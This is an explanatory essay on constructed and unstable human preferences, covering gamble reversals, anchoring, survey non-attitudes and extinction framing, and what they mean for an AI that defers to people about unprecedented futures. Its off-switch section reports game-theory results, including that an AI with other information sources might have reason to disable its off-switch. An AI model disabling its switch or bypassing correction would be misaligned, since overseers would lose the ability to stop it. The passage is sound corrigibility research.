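# Constructed and unstable human preferences about unprecedented futures

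## Why would an AI ask people about futures nobody has lived in, and what could go wrong?

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question, rather than one they already had and only need to recall. Psychologists and economists have studied constructed preferences since the late 1960s, at first with small gambles and later with consumer goods, medical treatments and environmental policies. They found that the wording of a question, and whether it asks for a choice, a rating or a price, can change what people appear to want. Constructed preferences now also matter to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human preferences, values or intentions. Several alignment researchers propose that an AI should ask people when it is unsure what they value. If the answer depends on how the AI asks, it is unclear what the AI has learned.

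The problem is likely to be worst for unprecedented futures, meaning those that nobody has lived in and that have no close past example. Suppose an AI is drafting a plan for the next 300 years and must choose between two futures, because early steps towards one close off the other. In future A, ten billion people live and age much as people do now. In future B, a trillion people live in simulated surroundings and do not age. The AI can estimate the energy and money each would need, but whether B is better than A depends on what people value, so it asks them.

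### Why asking looks sensible

Instead of asking people what they value, an AI could try to infer it from their behaviour, as inverse reinforcement learning methods do. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (Perry, 2018), Shah, then a doctoral student and later head of AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind, explained that people make systematic mistakes, so the AI has to guess at both their goals and their errors. An impossibility result shows that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. If Shah picks an apple over an orange, he may like apples, or he may like oranges and be very bad at getting what he likes. People still infer one another's goals fairly well, because they assume that others think much as they do. That assumption does not help with futures A and B, because nobody has ever acted on a choice between them and the AI has no behaviour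 to interpret.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) gives the formal argument for asking. A robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The action is worth U to the human, and doing nothing is worth zero. The robot is uncertain about U. If it decides alone, it can expect the larger of 0 and E[U], the average of U over its beliefs. If it waits, and the human knows U and stops the action exactly when U is negative, it can expect E[max(U, 0)]. Waiting is then never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Uncertainty about its objective therefore gives the robot a reason to accept correction. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to arbitrary beliefs and notes that the game covers any situation in which an agent can hand a decision to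 a human.

Suppose an AI thinks future B is 60% likely to be better than future A by 10 units and 40% likely to be worse by 10. Choosing B then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 units relative to choosing A. Leaving the choice to a person who knows which future is better raises this to 6, because that person picks B only when B is better. If the person is right with probability p, whichever future is better, the expected value of deferring is 10p − 4, which exceeds 2 only if p is above 0.6. If the person's answer is no better than a coin toss, deferring yields 1, so the AI would do better by choosing B itself.

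Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also broadly concluded that human error weighs against the benefit of uncertainty. They noted that their model is limited because the human is the robot's only source of information about the objective. A robot with other sources might have reason to disable the switch and learn what it needs elsewhere before deciding. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the human's answer as a signal from which the AI estimates the human's values. In this model, the AI never disables its switch if the human is fully rational. If the human's rationality is limited, the AI leaves the switch alone only when it is uncertain, and not always then.

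All of this mathematics uses U. The 2017 analysis assumes that U exists and defines it as something the human knows, though people may make mistakes when acting on it. This is a fair simplification for a household robot, but it is the step most open to doubt for a future with a trillion people who do not age.

### What deference takes for granted

An AI defers to a person when it settles a choice by that person's judgment instead of its own estimate of what is best. This makes sense only if the person has a judgment on the matter, reports it accurately, and still holds it when the consequences arrive. Each condition can fail on its own. A man may give a pollster his opinion of a bond issue he first heard of a minute ago. A diner who would rather have the fish may order the steak because the waiter made it sound better. A student who is certain at twenty that she could never live outside a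 city may feel differently at forty.

A preference is a ranking of one option over another, as when Ana would rather rent a quiet flat than a large one. Elicitation is any procedure for getting her to express that preference, such as a letting agent asking which flat she wants. Invariance is the requirement that her preference stay the same across equivalent descriptions and equivalent ways of asking. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) separates these two requirements. Description invariance means that Ana's ranking should not change if the agent tells her that the lift in the quiet building works 95 days in 100 instead of telling her that it fails 5 days in 100. Procedure invariance means that if she picks the quiet flat when asked to choose, she should also offer more rent for it when asked to name a figure for each.

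Slovic compares eliciting preferences with weighing objects. The heavier of two objects is the same whether they are compared on a pan balance or weighed one at a time on a sliding scale. Preferences, however, often change with the method, as when people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. If an AI elicits a preference for A by one method and for B by an equivalent one, it has conflicting instructions and no obvious reason to follow either.

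Researchers were slow to treat this as a serious possibility. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Knowing What You Want*, called it "an article of faith" in their field that people have reasonably well-defined opinions about what is desirable, and that careful questioning can bring those opinions out. On that view, a questionnaire measures opinions without changing them, much as a thermometer measures temperature. An AI that defers to whatever people tell it adopts the same view, in effect.

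Slovic opens his paper with a story from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler (1990) about three baseball umpires explaining how they call pitches. The first calls them as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." The first umpire stands for the view that values exist, like body temperature, and that people perceive and report them as best they can, perhaps with bias. The second stands for the view that people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third stands for the view that people commonly construct their values while answering. Tversky and Thaler judged that the evidence fitted the third view best, and Slovic agreed.

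An AI would have to act differently depending on whether people know, perceive or make their values. If people know their values, one honest answer is enough. If they perceive them with some bias, the AI can ask in several ways, estimate the bias and subtract it, much as a doctor allows for a thermometer that reads high. If people make their values by answering, their answers don't all measure the same quantity, and the average may not measure anything. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012) take a middle position in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*. They hold that people cannot know what they want in all possible situations and must build specific preferences from more basic values. A respondent could then have no ready ranking of A and B but still have firm convictions, perhaps about death or what makes a life real, that limit which ranking he can honestly build.

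Even a sincere and accurate answer may not last. Shah gave Perry the example of voting. Most people today would endorse one vote for each person, but if people could copy themselves as software, one person could make millions of copies and decide every election. The principle suits a world where copying is impossible, and people have not yet had to work out what they would want in its place. Shah advised that an AI should do what people want at present, ask for clarification, and let people adapt before it asks again, rather than infer a fixed set of values and optimise it into the far future. This advice is harder to follow in a 300-year plan, where the early choices decide who will be alive to answer later. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that alignment to a snapshot of changing preferences can misrepresent people's longer-term commitments, and that a system that helps form preferences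 partly produces the signals it follows.

### What the two futures lack

Ana has lived in flats before. If she chooses badly, she will know from the noise within a week, and she will probably choose again in a few years. She can visit friends in similar flats, and the rents are amounts of a size she handles every month. All of this informs and corrects her judgment, but almost none of it is available for the choice between A and B.

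Nobody has experienced life without ageing. Today's respondents would die long before the results of the choice were known, and no one gets to make it twice. Familiar cases are only partly similar. A respondent might think of a very old and contented relative, a video game, or a crowded city, and each comparison highlights a different feature of future B and may lead to a different answer. The scale is unfamiliar too. A trillion is more than a hundred times the number of people now alive, and few people have practice judging how much a number that large should affect their answer.

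The experiments that Slovic reviews give some reason to think that these gaps matter. Economists spent more than a decade trying to remove the inconsistency between how people choose gambles and how they price them. Higher stakes and clearer instructions did not remove it. Researchers finally succeeded in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic also says that people construct their preferences for options such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments, all of them far more ordinary than B. Extending the findings from gambles to whole futures is still an inference. People may bring strong principles to a question about ageing and death that they do not bring to a casino bet, and those principles could make their answers more stable even though they lack experience.

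### A small region of sensible judgments

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, described a similar worry in machine learning terms. A learning system often performs badly under distributional shift, meaning that the situations it encounters differ from those it was trained on. *Human safety problem*, a short wiki entry, gives the example of a speech model that was trained on clean recordings and performs poorly on noisy ones. The human equivalent is a person in a situation that their earlier experience did not prepare them for.

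In an online discussion that began in December 2018, Dai suggested that people's value judgments probably make sense only in a small, hard-to-define region of all possible situations and become more or less random outside it. In his view, an AI should not maximise the random part as if it were someone's real values. He thought AIs might take people outside the region by giving them great power too quickly, by putting them in situations so new that their moral development could not keep up, or by corrupting them while consulting them. He offered this as an intuition and admitted that he did not know how to state it formally.

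Another participant objected that a person comparing two wholly alien situations would feel indifferent rather than rank them at random, and asked by what standard a random ranking would be wrong if the person's values did produce one. Dai replied that values seem to apply to people's mental models of situations rather than directly to the physical world, so when a situation is too alien to model, there is nothing to evaluate. He also thought that values learned in childhood about familiar situations are plainly less arbitrary than values a cosmic ray happened to leave in the brain, and that random extrapolations look more like the latter. On this account, someone who judges future B is judging whatever picture of B they managed to form, and two respondents may be judging quite different pictures.

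Shah answered Dai in the same discussion. He agreed that quick, intuitive value judgments would go badly wrong outside present conditions, but he thought the analogy with machine learning was weaker than it seemed, because people can also reason explicitly and so should be able to notice when a case is strange. Dai granted that explicit reasoning might eventually reach correct judgments, given enough time and friendly discussion. But he wrote that it is often wrong in the short and even medium run, that perhaps only a few people are good enough at it to get there, and that some extremely persuasive arguments are mistaken. He added that intuition and reasoning check each other, since people feel confused when the two disagree, but the check fails if both err in the same direction or if people are confident enough in one to override the other. Shah accepted most of this, but said that explicit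 reasoning has generalised well to environments far from the one in which humans evolved, so the case against it is less clear than the case against intuition.

Dai still considers the problem important. *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list he published in November 2025, still includes distributional shift as a source of human safety problems. Neither Dai nor Shah offered measurements, and the strength of Shah's point depends largely on what kind of reasoning it covers. Shah's first reply defended the probabilities that people reach by explicit reasoning, which can be checked. The best-known successes of reasoning far from the ancestral environment, in engineering and medicine, were also tested, for example by seeing whether an aircraft flew. Shah's point therefore gives good support to people's reasoning about what future B would contain, how much energy it would use or how likely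 it is to fail. It gives less support to their verdict that B is better than A, since they will get no test of that verdict. Moral reasoning has some record outside the conditions in which it evolved, for instance in laws that protect strangers in cities of millions, but people worked those laws out over generations while living under them.

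## Do people have preferences before they are asked?

The evidence that people construct preferences while answering began with studies of gambles. By 1980 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein had generalized the argument in *Knowing What You Want*. They argued that when people do not know what they want, a confusing question adds random error, and a question that hints at a right answer adds systematic error. A question can also make a vague opinion look clear and extreme. In 1995 Slovic went further, arguing that people usually construct their preferences when the options are important and complex, and that the results depend on time pressure, the form of the answer and many other details of the task.

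### Two bets in a casino

In 1968 Slovic and Lichtenstein reported that people attend to different features of a gamble depending on what they are asked. The chances of winning and losing most influenced ratings and choices, while the sums of money most influenced prices. They therefore predicted that, for some pairs of bets, people would choose one but put a higher price on the other. They tested this several times, once on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, with chips worth 25 cents each.

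In a typical pair, the safe bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, so a player could reasonably prefer either. Each player chose between the bets and later named the lowest price they would accept for each. Players chose the two bets about equally often, but they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among players who had chosen the safe bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

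These answers conflict with procedure invariance. Call the safe bet H, for its high chance of winning, and the long shot L, and write C(H) and C(L) for a player's two prices. If choosing and pricing measure the same preference, she should be indifferent between a bet and its price. With ≻ for "preferred to" and ~ for "worth the same as", the answers of a player who chose the safe bet then imply:

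C(H) ~ H ≻ L ~ C(L)

Suppose a player values a safe bet at 10 chips and a long shot at 20, but would rather have the safe bet. Her answers imply that she would rather have 10 chips than 20. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that people who stuck to such answers could lose money indefinitely. An experimenter can sell the player the long shot for 20 chips, swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for 10. She is then 10 chips poorer and holds no bet, so the experimenter can repeat the trades.

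Economists saw that this threatened their theory of choice. David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) listed thirteen reasons why the effect might not matter to economics, including that participants might have behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. The reversals remained after Grether and Plott added incentives, let participants say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions.

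The contradiction could arise because pricing and choosing measure different things, or because the player's preferences are intransitive, meaning that they run in a circle even when she only makes choices. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman (1990) separated the two explanations by adding a sure sum that lay between a person's two prices. Suppose the player above is offered 15 chips as an alternative to each bet. If she takes the long shot over the 15 chips, and the 15 chips over the safe bet, her choices run in a circle. If she takes the 15 chips over the long shot, she overpriced the long shot, which she had valued at 20. If she takes the safe bet over the 15 chips, she underpriced the safe bet.

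Between 40% and 50% of responses in this experiment were reversals. Only 10% of the reversals were intransitive, and the other 90% came from the difference between choosing and pricing. Overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals. An AI that only asked people to choose, or only asked them for prices, would usually get an orderly set of preferences, but the two methods would produce different sets. Slovic warns that the word "overpricing" does not mean that choices reveal the true preference and prices distort it.

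### Why the question changes the answer

Slovic and his colleagues explained the overpricing by scale compatibility, the idea that a feature of an option gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. Someone who must answer in dollars focuses more on the dollar payoffs, which need no translation. When Slovic, Griffin and Tversky replaced some of the money prizes with things such as a dinner for two or a week's pass to every cinema in town, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occur without risk. In another study, participants chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years 74% of the time, but put a higher price on the later payment 75% of the time.

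Anchoring is one way the payoff gains this extra weight. A person pricing an attractive bet seems to start from the amount to win, then adjust down for the chance of not winning and the possible loss. The adjustment is rough, so the price stays close to the starting point.

When people choose between options, they tend to take the one that is better on the most important feature, which is easier than working out a trade-off and easier to justify. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) asked people to choose between two road safety programmes, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other participants saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in a number that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. In a similar study, 41% of participants chose cleaner air over a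 better computer but put a higher money value on the computer. The end of ageing is clearly Future B's leading feature, and people might give it more weight when choosing between A and B than when stating how much of something else they would give up for it.

Query theory explains constructed preferences by the order in which reasons come to mind. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed it in 2007 to explain why people ask more for something they own than they would pay to buy it. On their account, people decide what a thing is worth by searching memory for one kind of reason at a time, such as reasons for owning it and then reasons against. The first search brings back more reasons, which make it harder to recall reasons of the other kind. Sellers start with reasons for owning the thing and buyers with reasons against, so sellers value it more highly.

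Researchers tested this by having participants write down their reasons as they thought of them, then scored the order from −1 (every reason against comes first) to 1 (every reason for comes first). Sellers scored 0.62 and buyers 0.26. When researchers told people to start with the question they would normally have left until later, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank or disappeared. If the theory also holds for whole futures, two people with the same reasons could reach different verdicts on B because one thought first of an end to dying and the other of simulated surroundings.

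### Arbitrary levels, orderly differences

Preference reversals leave open how much of a preference people have before they are asked. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) proposed that people often know how things compare but not what any of them is worth. They showed 55 MBA students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student said whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. The students knew that either answer might lead to a real purchase. Those whose digits fell in the top fifth were willing to pay $56 on average for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet the vast majority valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the highly rated wine above the ordinary one.

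Students may partly remember the prices of keyboards, so the next experiments used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. Participants heard a high-pitched tone for 30 seconds, then said whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents or, in another group, for 50 cents. Over nine rounds, they then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear it for 10, 30 and 60 seconds. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for about 40, and this gap did not close over the nine rounds. Both groups asked for more money for longer sounds, in similar proportions.

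Ariely and colleagues proposed that a person begins with a range of acceptable prices. If the first price they hear falls inside the range, almost anything can determine their decision, and they then treat that decision as a precedent for similar ones. A later experiment, which gave participants three prices in turn, each with a different noise, supported this explanation. The first price still influenced how much they asked for the third noise, and it had more effect than the price they had just heard. An AI could easily mistake this kind of consistency for a preference the person already had. Someone who answers a hundred questions about the future consistently may be following their first answer, which may have depended on an accident of wording.

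The arbitrariness did not depend on money. In the last experiment, people chose between drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar and listening to the noise. Those who had first considered one minute of noise would endure an average of 82 seconds to avoid the drink, and those who had first considered three minutes would endure 162. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same three researchers, reports cases in which people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

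The effect was weaker in later tests. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, repeated the study of consumer products with several variations. Combining their results with earlier ones, they found an average correlation of 0.27 between the arbitrary number and the price people offered, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original. Each extra dollar in the number raised offers by about 23 cents. The effect was weaker when the arbitrary numbers covered less of the range of prices people would pay. Asking people to recall what they had paid for similar things did not weaken it.

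By contrast, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak effects for goods and none for lotteries. Another team repeated the noise experiment and called the result a failure to replicate, because the effect was about half the original size and could have been chance (p = 0.253). Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, disagreed, because the new data were too imprecise to distinguish a sizeable effect from none. Nearly half the valuations were 10 cents or less, which left them little room to fall.

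Reviews leave some doubt about how much a purely random number can change a price. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, analysed 53 studies of prices and found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies reported and larger when the number was not random. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which reviewed anchoring in general, found a large overall effect that shrank or vanished when the numbers were random or participants had incentives. Li and colleagues, however, found no clear difference when money was at stake.

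These independent tests matter more than usual because journals have retracted other work by Ariely. According to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted after sleuths find signs of data tampering* (2026), a psychology journal retracted his 2002 paper on deadlines in September 2026, and another journal had earlier retracted his 2012 paper on dishonesty. Neither retraction concerns *Coherent Arbitrariness*. Simonsohn and his colleagues found no sign of selective reporting in the 2003 results, but their check would not detect altered data. The replications are therefore a better guide to the size of the effect than the original experiments.

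The stable rankings may not carry over to a choice between futures A and B, even if an AI only needs to know which is better. In those rankings, people compared a better wine with a lesser one, or the noise with everyday annoyances such as missing a bus. Future B has more people and no ageing, while the people in future A live in surroundings that nobody simulated. To rank the two, a person must decide how much of one good makes up for the loss of another. In the experiment with the vinegar drink, that rate of exchange changed with the arbitrary number.

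### Opinions on matters people have not thought about

Political scientists found the same problem in opinion surveys. In 1964 Philip Converse analysed interviews in which the same Americans had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart, which would be surprising if people were gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that a minority had firm opinions and the rest, who had no opinion on the matter, answered as though they were tossing a coin. He called their answers non-attitudes. The same question now arises about the ratings people give when they help to train AI systems.

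John Zaller offered a less bleak account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people have many, often conflicting, reasons that might push them to one side or the other of an issue, which he called considerations. Their survey answers reflect whichever considerations happen to be on their minds at that moment. The wording of the question, or an item in that day's news, can bring some to mind but not others.

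An invented example shows how unstable such answers can be. Suppose a woman has ten considerations about future B, six in favour and four against. Each time she is asked, three of them come to mind at random, and she answers with the majority. She will favour B two times in three. If a researcher asks her on two occasions, her answers will agree only five times in nine, hardly better than a coin toss, although her ten considerations never changed. If she thought of nine each time, she would always favour B.

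Converse and Zaller would therefore give an AI different advice about the same inconsistent respondent. If she has a non-attitude, averaging her answers won't reveal a preference. If she is sampling from a settled stock of considerations, asking again or giving her longer to think will bring out those considerations. Zaller's account fits a familiar controversy better than an unprecedented future, because people collect considerations about taxes or housing over years of news and conversation. Someone who first hears of future B from the interviewer may have few considerations beyond those the writer of the description chose to include.

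### Plott's reply

Charles Plott, who had tried with Grether to make preference reversals disappear, gave the best-known defence of the idea that people have preferences before they are asked. In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* (1986), he accepted that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice, but defended keeping it because no alternative accomplishes as much. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, summarises it as the view that people have coherent preferences that their decisions do not always reveal. Biases can influence people in an unfamiliar task, but with enough incentive and experience they make considered choices that reflect stable underlying preferences. On this view, the casino players contradicted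 themselves because they were new to the task.

The market experiments are good evidence for Plott's view. Knez and Smith (1986) let participants trade bets and still saw preference reversals. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) saw reversals even when they took money from participants whose prices and choices disagreed. Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether (1994) finally removed the reversals by running repeated markets with feedback and harsh penalties.

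But those penalties apply only to inconsistency. A player who loses money because she chose the safe bet and priced the long shot higher can stop losing it by lowering her price for the long shot or by starting to choose it. Either change makes her consistent without showing that she has found a preference she already had. A better test is whether people who start from different arbitrary numbers arrive at the same price. When Ariely and colleagues auctioned the noise among groups of six to eight students, bids within each group moved closer together over nine rounds, but the groups did not converge on one price. The average payment per sound was 59 cents in groups that had first considered a dollar and 8 cents in groups that had first considered 10 cents. The experiment had only 53 participants and comes from the paper that most needs independent support. Sugden also reports that when he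 and his colleagues tested Plott's hypothesis, departures from the standard theory of choice under risk often persisted after repeated experience with real incentives, sometimes in markets.

Even if Plott is right about bets, people choosing between futures almost entirely lack the conditions that help them discover their preferences, because nobody makes such a choice twice or lives to see its results. Descendants in future B would know what B is like, but they could not compare it with A. An AI could penalise people for inconsistent answers, but this would teach them to be consistent without showing them which future they would like.

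Parts of B might be easier to learn about, because people can spend time in simulated surroundings and come back, much as Ana can visit a friend's flat. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) describe a middle ground, which they say most researchers accept, in which consumers construct preferences when they are new to something. Experience could therefore settle opinions about parts of a future, but not about how those parts add up to a life without ageing among a trillion people.

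A supporter of Plott could answer that the preference may exist even though nobody will ever discover it. Even if it does, an AI that has to ask people what they prefer could not learn it, however much it asked.

Kahneman objected that Plott assumed rationality was present but hidden whenever people failed to show it, and used psychology only to explain the failures. He compared this to a science of vision that explained illusions and took accurate sight for granted. Still, he believed that people sometimes have true preferences. Emailing with Sugden in 2015, he suggested that people often know which of their conflicting answers better expresses who they are. His example was a pair of questions about someone arriving at a theatre. One asked whether they would buy a new ticket after losing theirs, and the other whether they would buy a ticket after losing the same sum in cash. People who answered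 the ticket question first often said no, then changed to yes when they reached the cash question. People who answered the cash question first said yes to both. Kahneman inferred that respondents trusted the broader view of the loss more.

This observation was informal, as was another that points the other way. Kahneman found that people were dumbfounded when they saw that they had given conflicting answers to the same choice, described once in lives saved and once in lives lost. Neither description seemed to reveal more about what they wanted, and he wrote that "Preference is gone". He thought the moral emotion in such cases attaches to the change described, not to the final state. Futures A and B involve deaths and population growth that either happen or do not, so they may be closer to the question about lives than to the one about theatre tickets. Sugden was more sceptical and doubted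 that people have a true self with settled preferences at all.

### Basic values and worked-out preferences

Fischhoff's position lies between Plott's and the view that answers reflect no underlying preferences. His 1991 article *Value Elicitation* contrasted two philosophies. According to the philosophy of articulated values, people already have an answer to any question about what they want, and an interviewer only needs to ask clearly. In the philosophy of basic values, the middle position he later restated with Lichtenstein and Slovic, people have settled answers only to the most familiar questions. He also allowed for cases in between, where people have thought through some aspects of an issue but not others.

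Fischhoff and colleagues later added that people look for cues while they work out an answer, in a world that "might be indifferent, helpful, or manipulative". Advertisers and politicians try to supply cues that serve their own interests. People have a better chance of learning what they want when they better understand what is shaping their inferences.

This position explains much of the evidence. A student can know that she prefers good wine to ordinary wine without knowing how many dollars the difference is worth, because she still has to work out the dollar figure. The position also gives an AI something to defer to, since a respondent who keeps changing his mind about B may say each time that he fears death and wants his friendships to be real.

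The respondent's basic values may not lead to a single answer. He may reason his way to B if he thinks first about death, or to A if he thinks first about whether friendships in simulated surroundings are real, without making a mistake in either case. The psychologist David Krantz (1991), whom Slovic quotes, thought that people have many goals that cannot be measured against one another, and that they may therefore have only a partial ordering of their options. In that case the respondent has real convictions about death and friendship but no preference between A and B, and any choice he makes between them will depend partly on the question.

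## How much do judgments about extinction and future generations depend on the question?

Two versions of a question can differ in several ways, and the kind of difference matters when people's answers change. Equivalence framing states the same facts in different words, as when a letting agent says how often the lift works instead of how often it fails. Emphasis framing makes some considerations more prominent than others, as when one newspaper presents a new runway as a source of jobs and another as a source of noise.

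An AI that asks people about extinction or future generations can get different answers for several reasons. The wording alone may change their preferences, as when someone ranks the same flats differently because an agent describes them differently. This violates description invariance. A reader who supports a runway after an article about jobs and opposes it after one about noise has not contradicted himself in the same way, because each article reminded him of something that bears on the decision. A question can also add a fact, such as a ban on night flights, and a person who then changes his mind is answering a new question.

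### The disease problem

The best-known example of equivalence framing comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain programme. Another group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain programme. People were dumbfounded when Kahneman showed them their conflicting answers to this problem.

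The effect is real but smaller than it first appeared. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the problem in 36 samples with more than 6,000 participants, as part of the project *Investigating Variation in Replicability*. They found a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 in the original. Other researchers have often found that describing the outcomes as deaths makes more people gamble but doesn't change the majority choice.

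Researchers also dispute whether readers take the two descriptions to be equivalent. David Mandel (2014) argued that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. On that reading, the certain programme really is better in the first version. The effect disappeared when he added "exactly" to the descriptions. But Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin (2016) still found it after removing the ambiguity.

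### Five versions of extinction

Researchers studying judgments about extinction have mostly varied the emphasis or the facts in their questions. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is the best and extinction the worst, but he asked whether the difference between the first and second outcomes is greater than the difference between the second and third. He expected most people to choose the first difference, since it accounts for almost all the deaths. He thought the second was greater, because only extinction prevents all later generations from existing.

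Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a similar question to 1,251 people in Britain. They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the share of people killed from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which was greater, the step from no catastrophe to 80% killed or the step from 80% to 100%. Schubert and colleagues counted people who chose the second step as finding extinction uniquely bad.

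Each participant saw one of five versions. The table shows the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad in the British study and a repeat with 855 Americans.

| Version | What participants read | Britain | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| Animals | A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | A catastrophe leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
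| Salience | The control text, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Utopia | Unless everyone dies, humanity has a very long future without war, crime or depression | 77% | 67% |

The US results followed nearly the same pattern, although the difference between the sterilisation and control versions there could have been due to chance (p = 0.059). Among 196 Oxford students, who saw only two of the versions, 37% found extinction uniquely bad in the control version and 77% in the utopia version.

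Schubert and colleagues asked the second question only of people who had given the expected ranking. In Britain, that was 83% of people in the control version, 78% in the salience version and 87% in the utopia version. These differences do not explain the pattern, because among everyone who saw each version, 19%, 39% and 67% respectively found extinction uniquely bad.

Each person saw only one version, so the data do not show who would have changed their answer. But if the British groups were alike, the gap of 53 percentage points between the control and utopia versions means that at least 53 in 100 people would have answered the two differently.

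### Which of these shifts are mistakes?

Each of the five versions differs from the others in more than wording, so the spread from 23% to 77% is not a framing error like the one in the disease problem.

The utopia version adds information about how good future lives would be. If extinction is bad partly because of the lives it prevents, it is worse when those lives would have been better. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that the better people expected the future to be, the worse they judged extinction (a correlation of 0.51). On average, they expected the future to be about as good as the present. Participants in the control version had to imagine the future themselves, and many may have applied the same values as the utopia group to a less cheerful future. An AI could reconcile such answers by asking people what future they had in mind.

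The sterilisation version also changes the facts. Nobody dies in the catastrophe, so participants who care most about the victims should see the first step as smaller. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people in the control group had focused on the immediate death and suffering. That focus could be an oversight or a moral view. Some philosophers hold, after long reflection, that extinction is bad only to the extent that it causes suffering.

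The salience version is harder to judge. In it, participants read that humanity could have a long future if some people survived, and none if everyone died. If someone had not thought of this and changed her answer when she did, her new answer is probably better. Schubert and colleagues lean towards this view and suggest that more careful reflection might lead more people to find extinction uniquely bad. In both countries, participants who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were somewhat more likely to find it uniquely bad.

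However, the reminder covered only one side. Asking participants to remember the grief and pain of the billions who die, which is also relevant, might have moved answers the other way. The reminder also printed "the long-term consequences" in bold, so participants could guess what the researchers wanted them to weigh. It also stated that humanity could recover from losing most of its people, which some participants may have doubted. The rise from 23% to 50% therefore combines the effects of an overlooked consideration, a hint and a new fact, and neither figure is a good estimate of the share of people who really find extinction uniquely bad.

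One group gave much the same answer in both versions. Schubert and colleagues recruited 71 people who named reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, as their most important cause. Of these, 86% found extinction uniquely bad in the control version and 95% in the utopia version, a difference that could be chance. Their answers may have been steady because they had already thought about the question. But the researchers selected them for a commitment that nearly guarantees this answer, so their responses are little evidence of what most people would conclude after more thought. An AI that gave weight only to steady answers would let this small group decide for everyone else.

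### The highest priority, or sixth on a list

Questions about how much priority preventing extinction deserves produced clearer contradictions. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risks of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general", and about 63% agreed. The median participant thought that 11% of the world's income should go to reducing these risks, roughly the share the world now spends on health.

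The researchers then asked another 251 Americans to rank eight issues, with 1 as the most important. Extinction had an average rank of 5.32, behind healthcare (2.63), poverty (2.84), education (3.45), homelessness (4.18) and law and order (5.05). Only transportation and car crashes ranked lower. With an average of 5.32, at most 38% of participants could have ranked extinction first, and only if everyone else ranked it last.

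The two groups were different people, surveyed almost two years apart, but the form of the question probably explains much of the gap. The first group saw no competing issues, and some may have agreed simply to say that extinction matters a great deal. The ranking made people consider what they would give lower priority, so it is a better guide for dividing a budget among rival uses.

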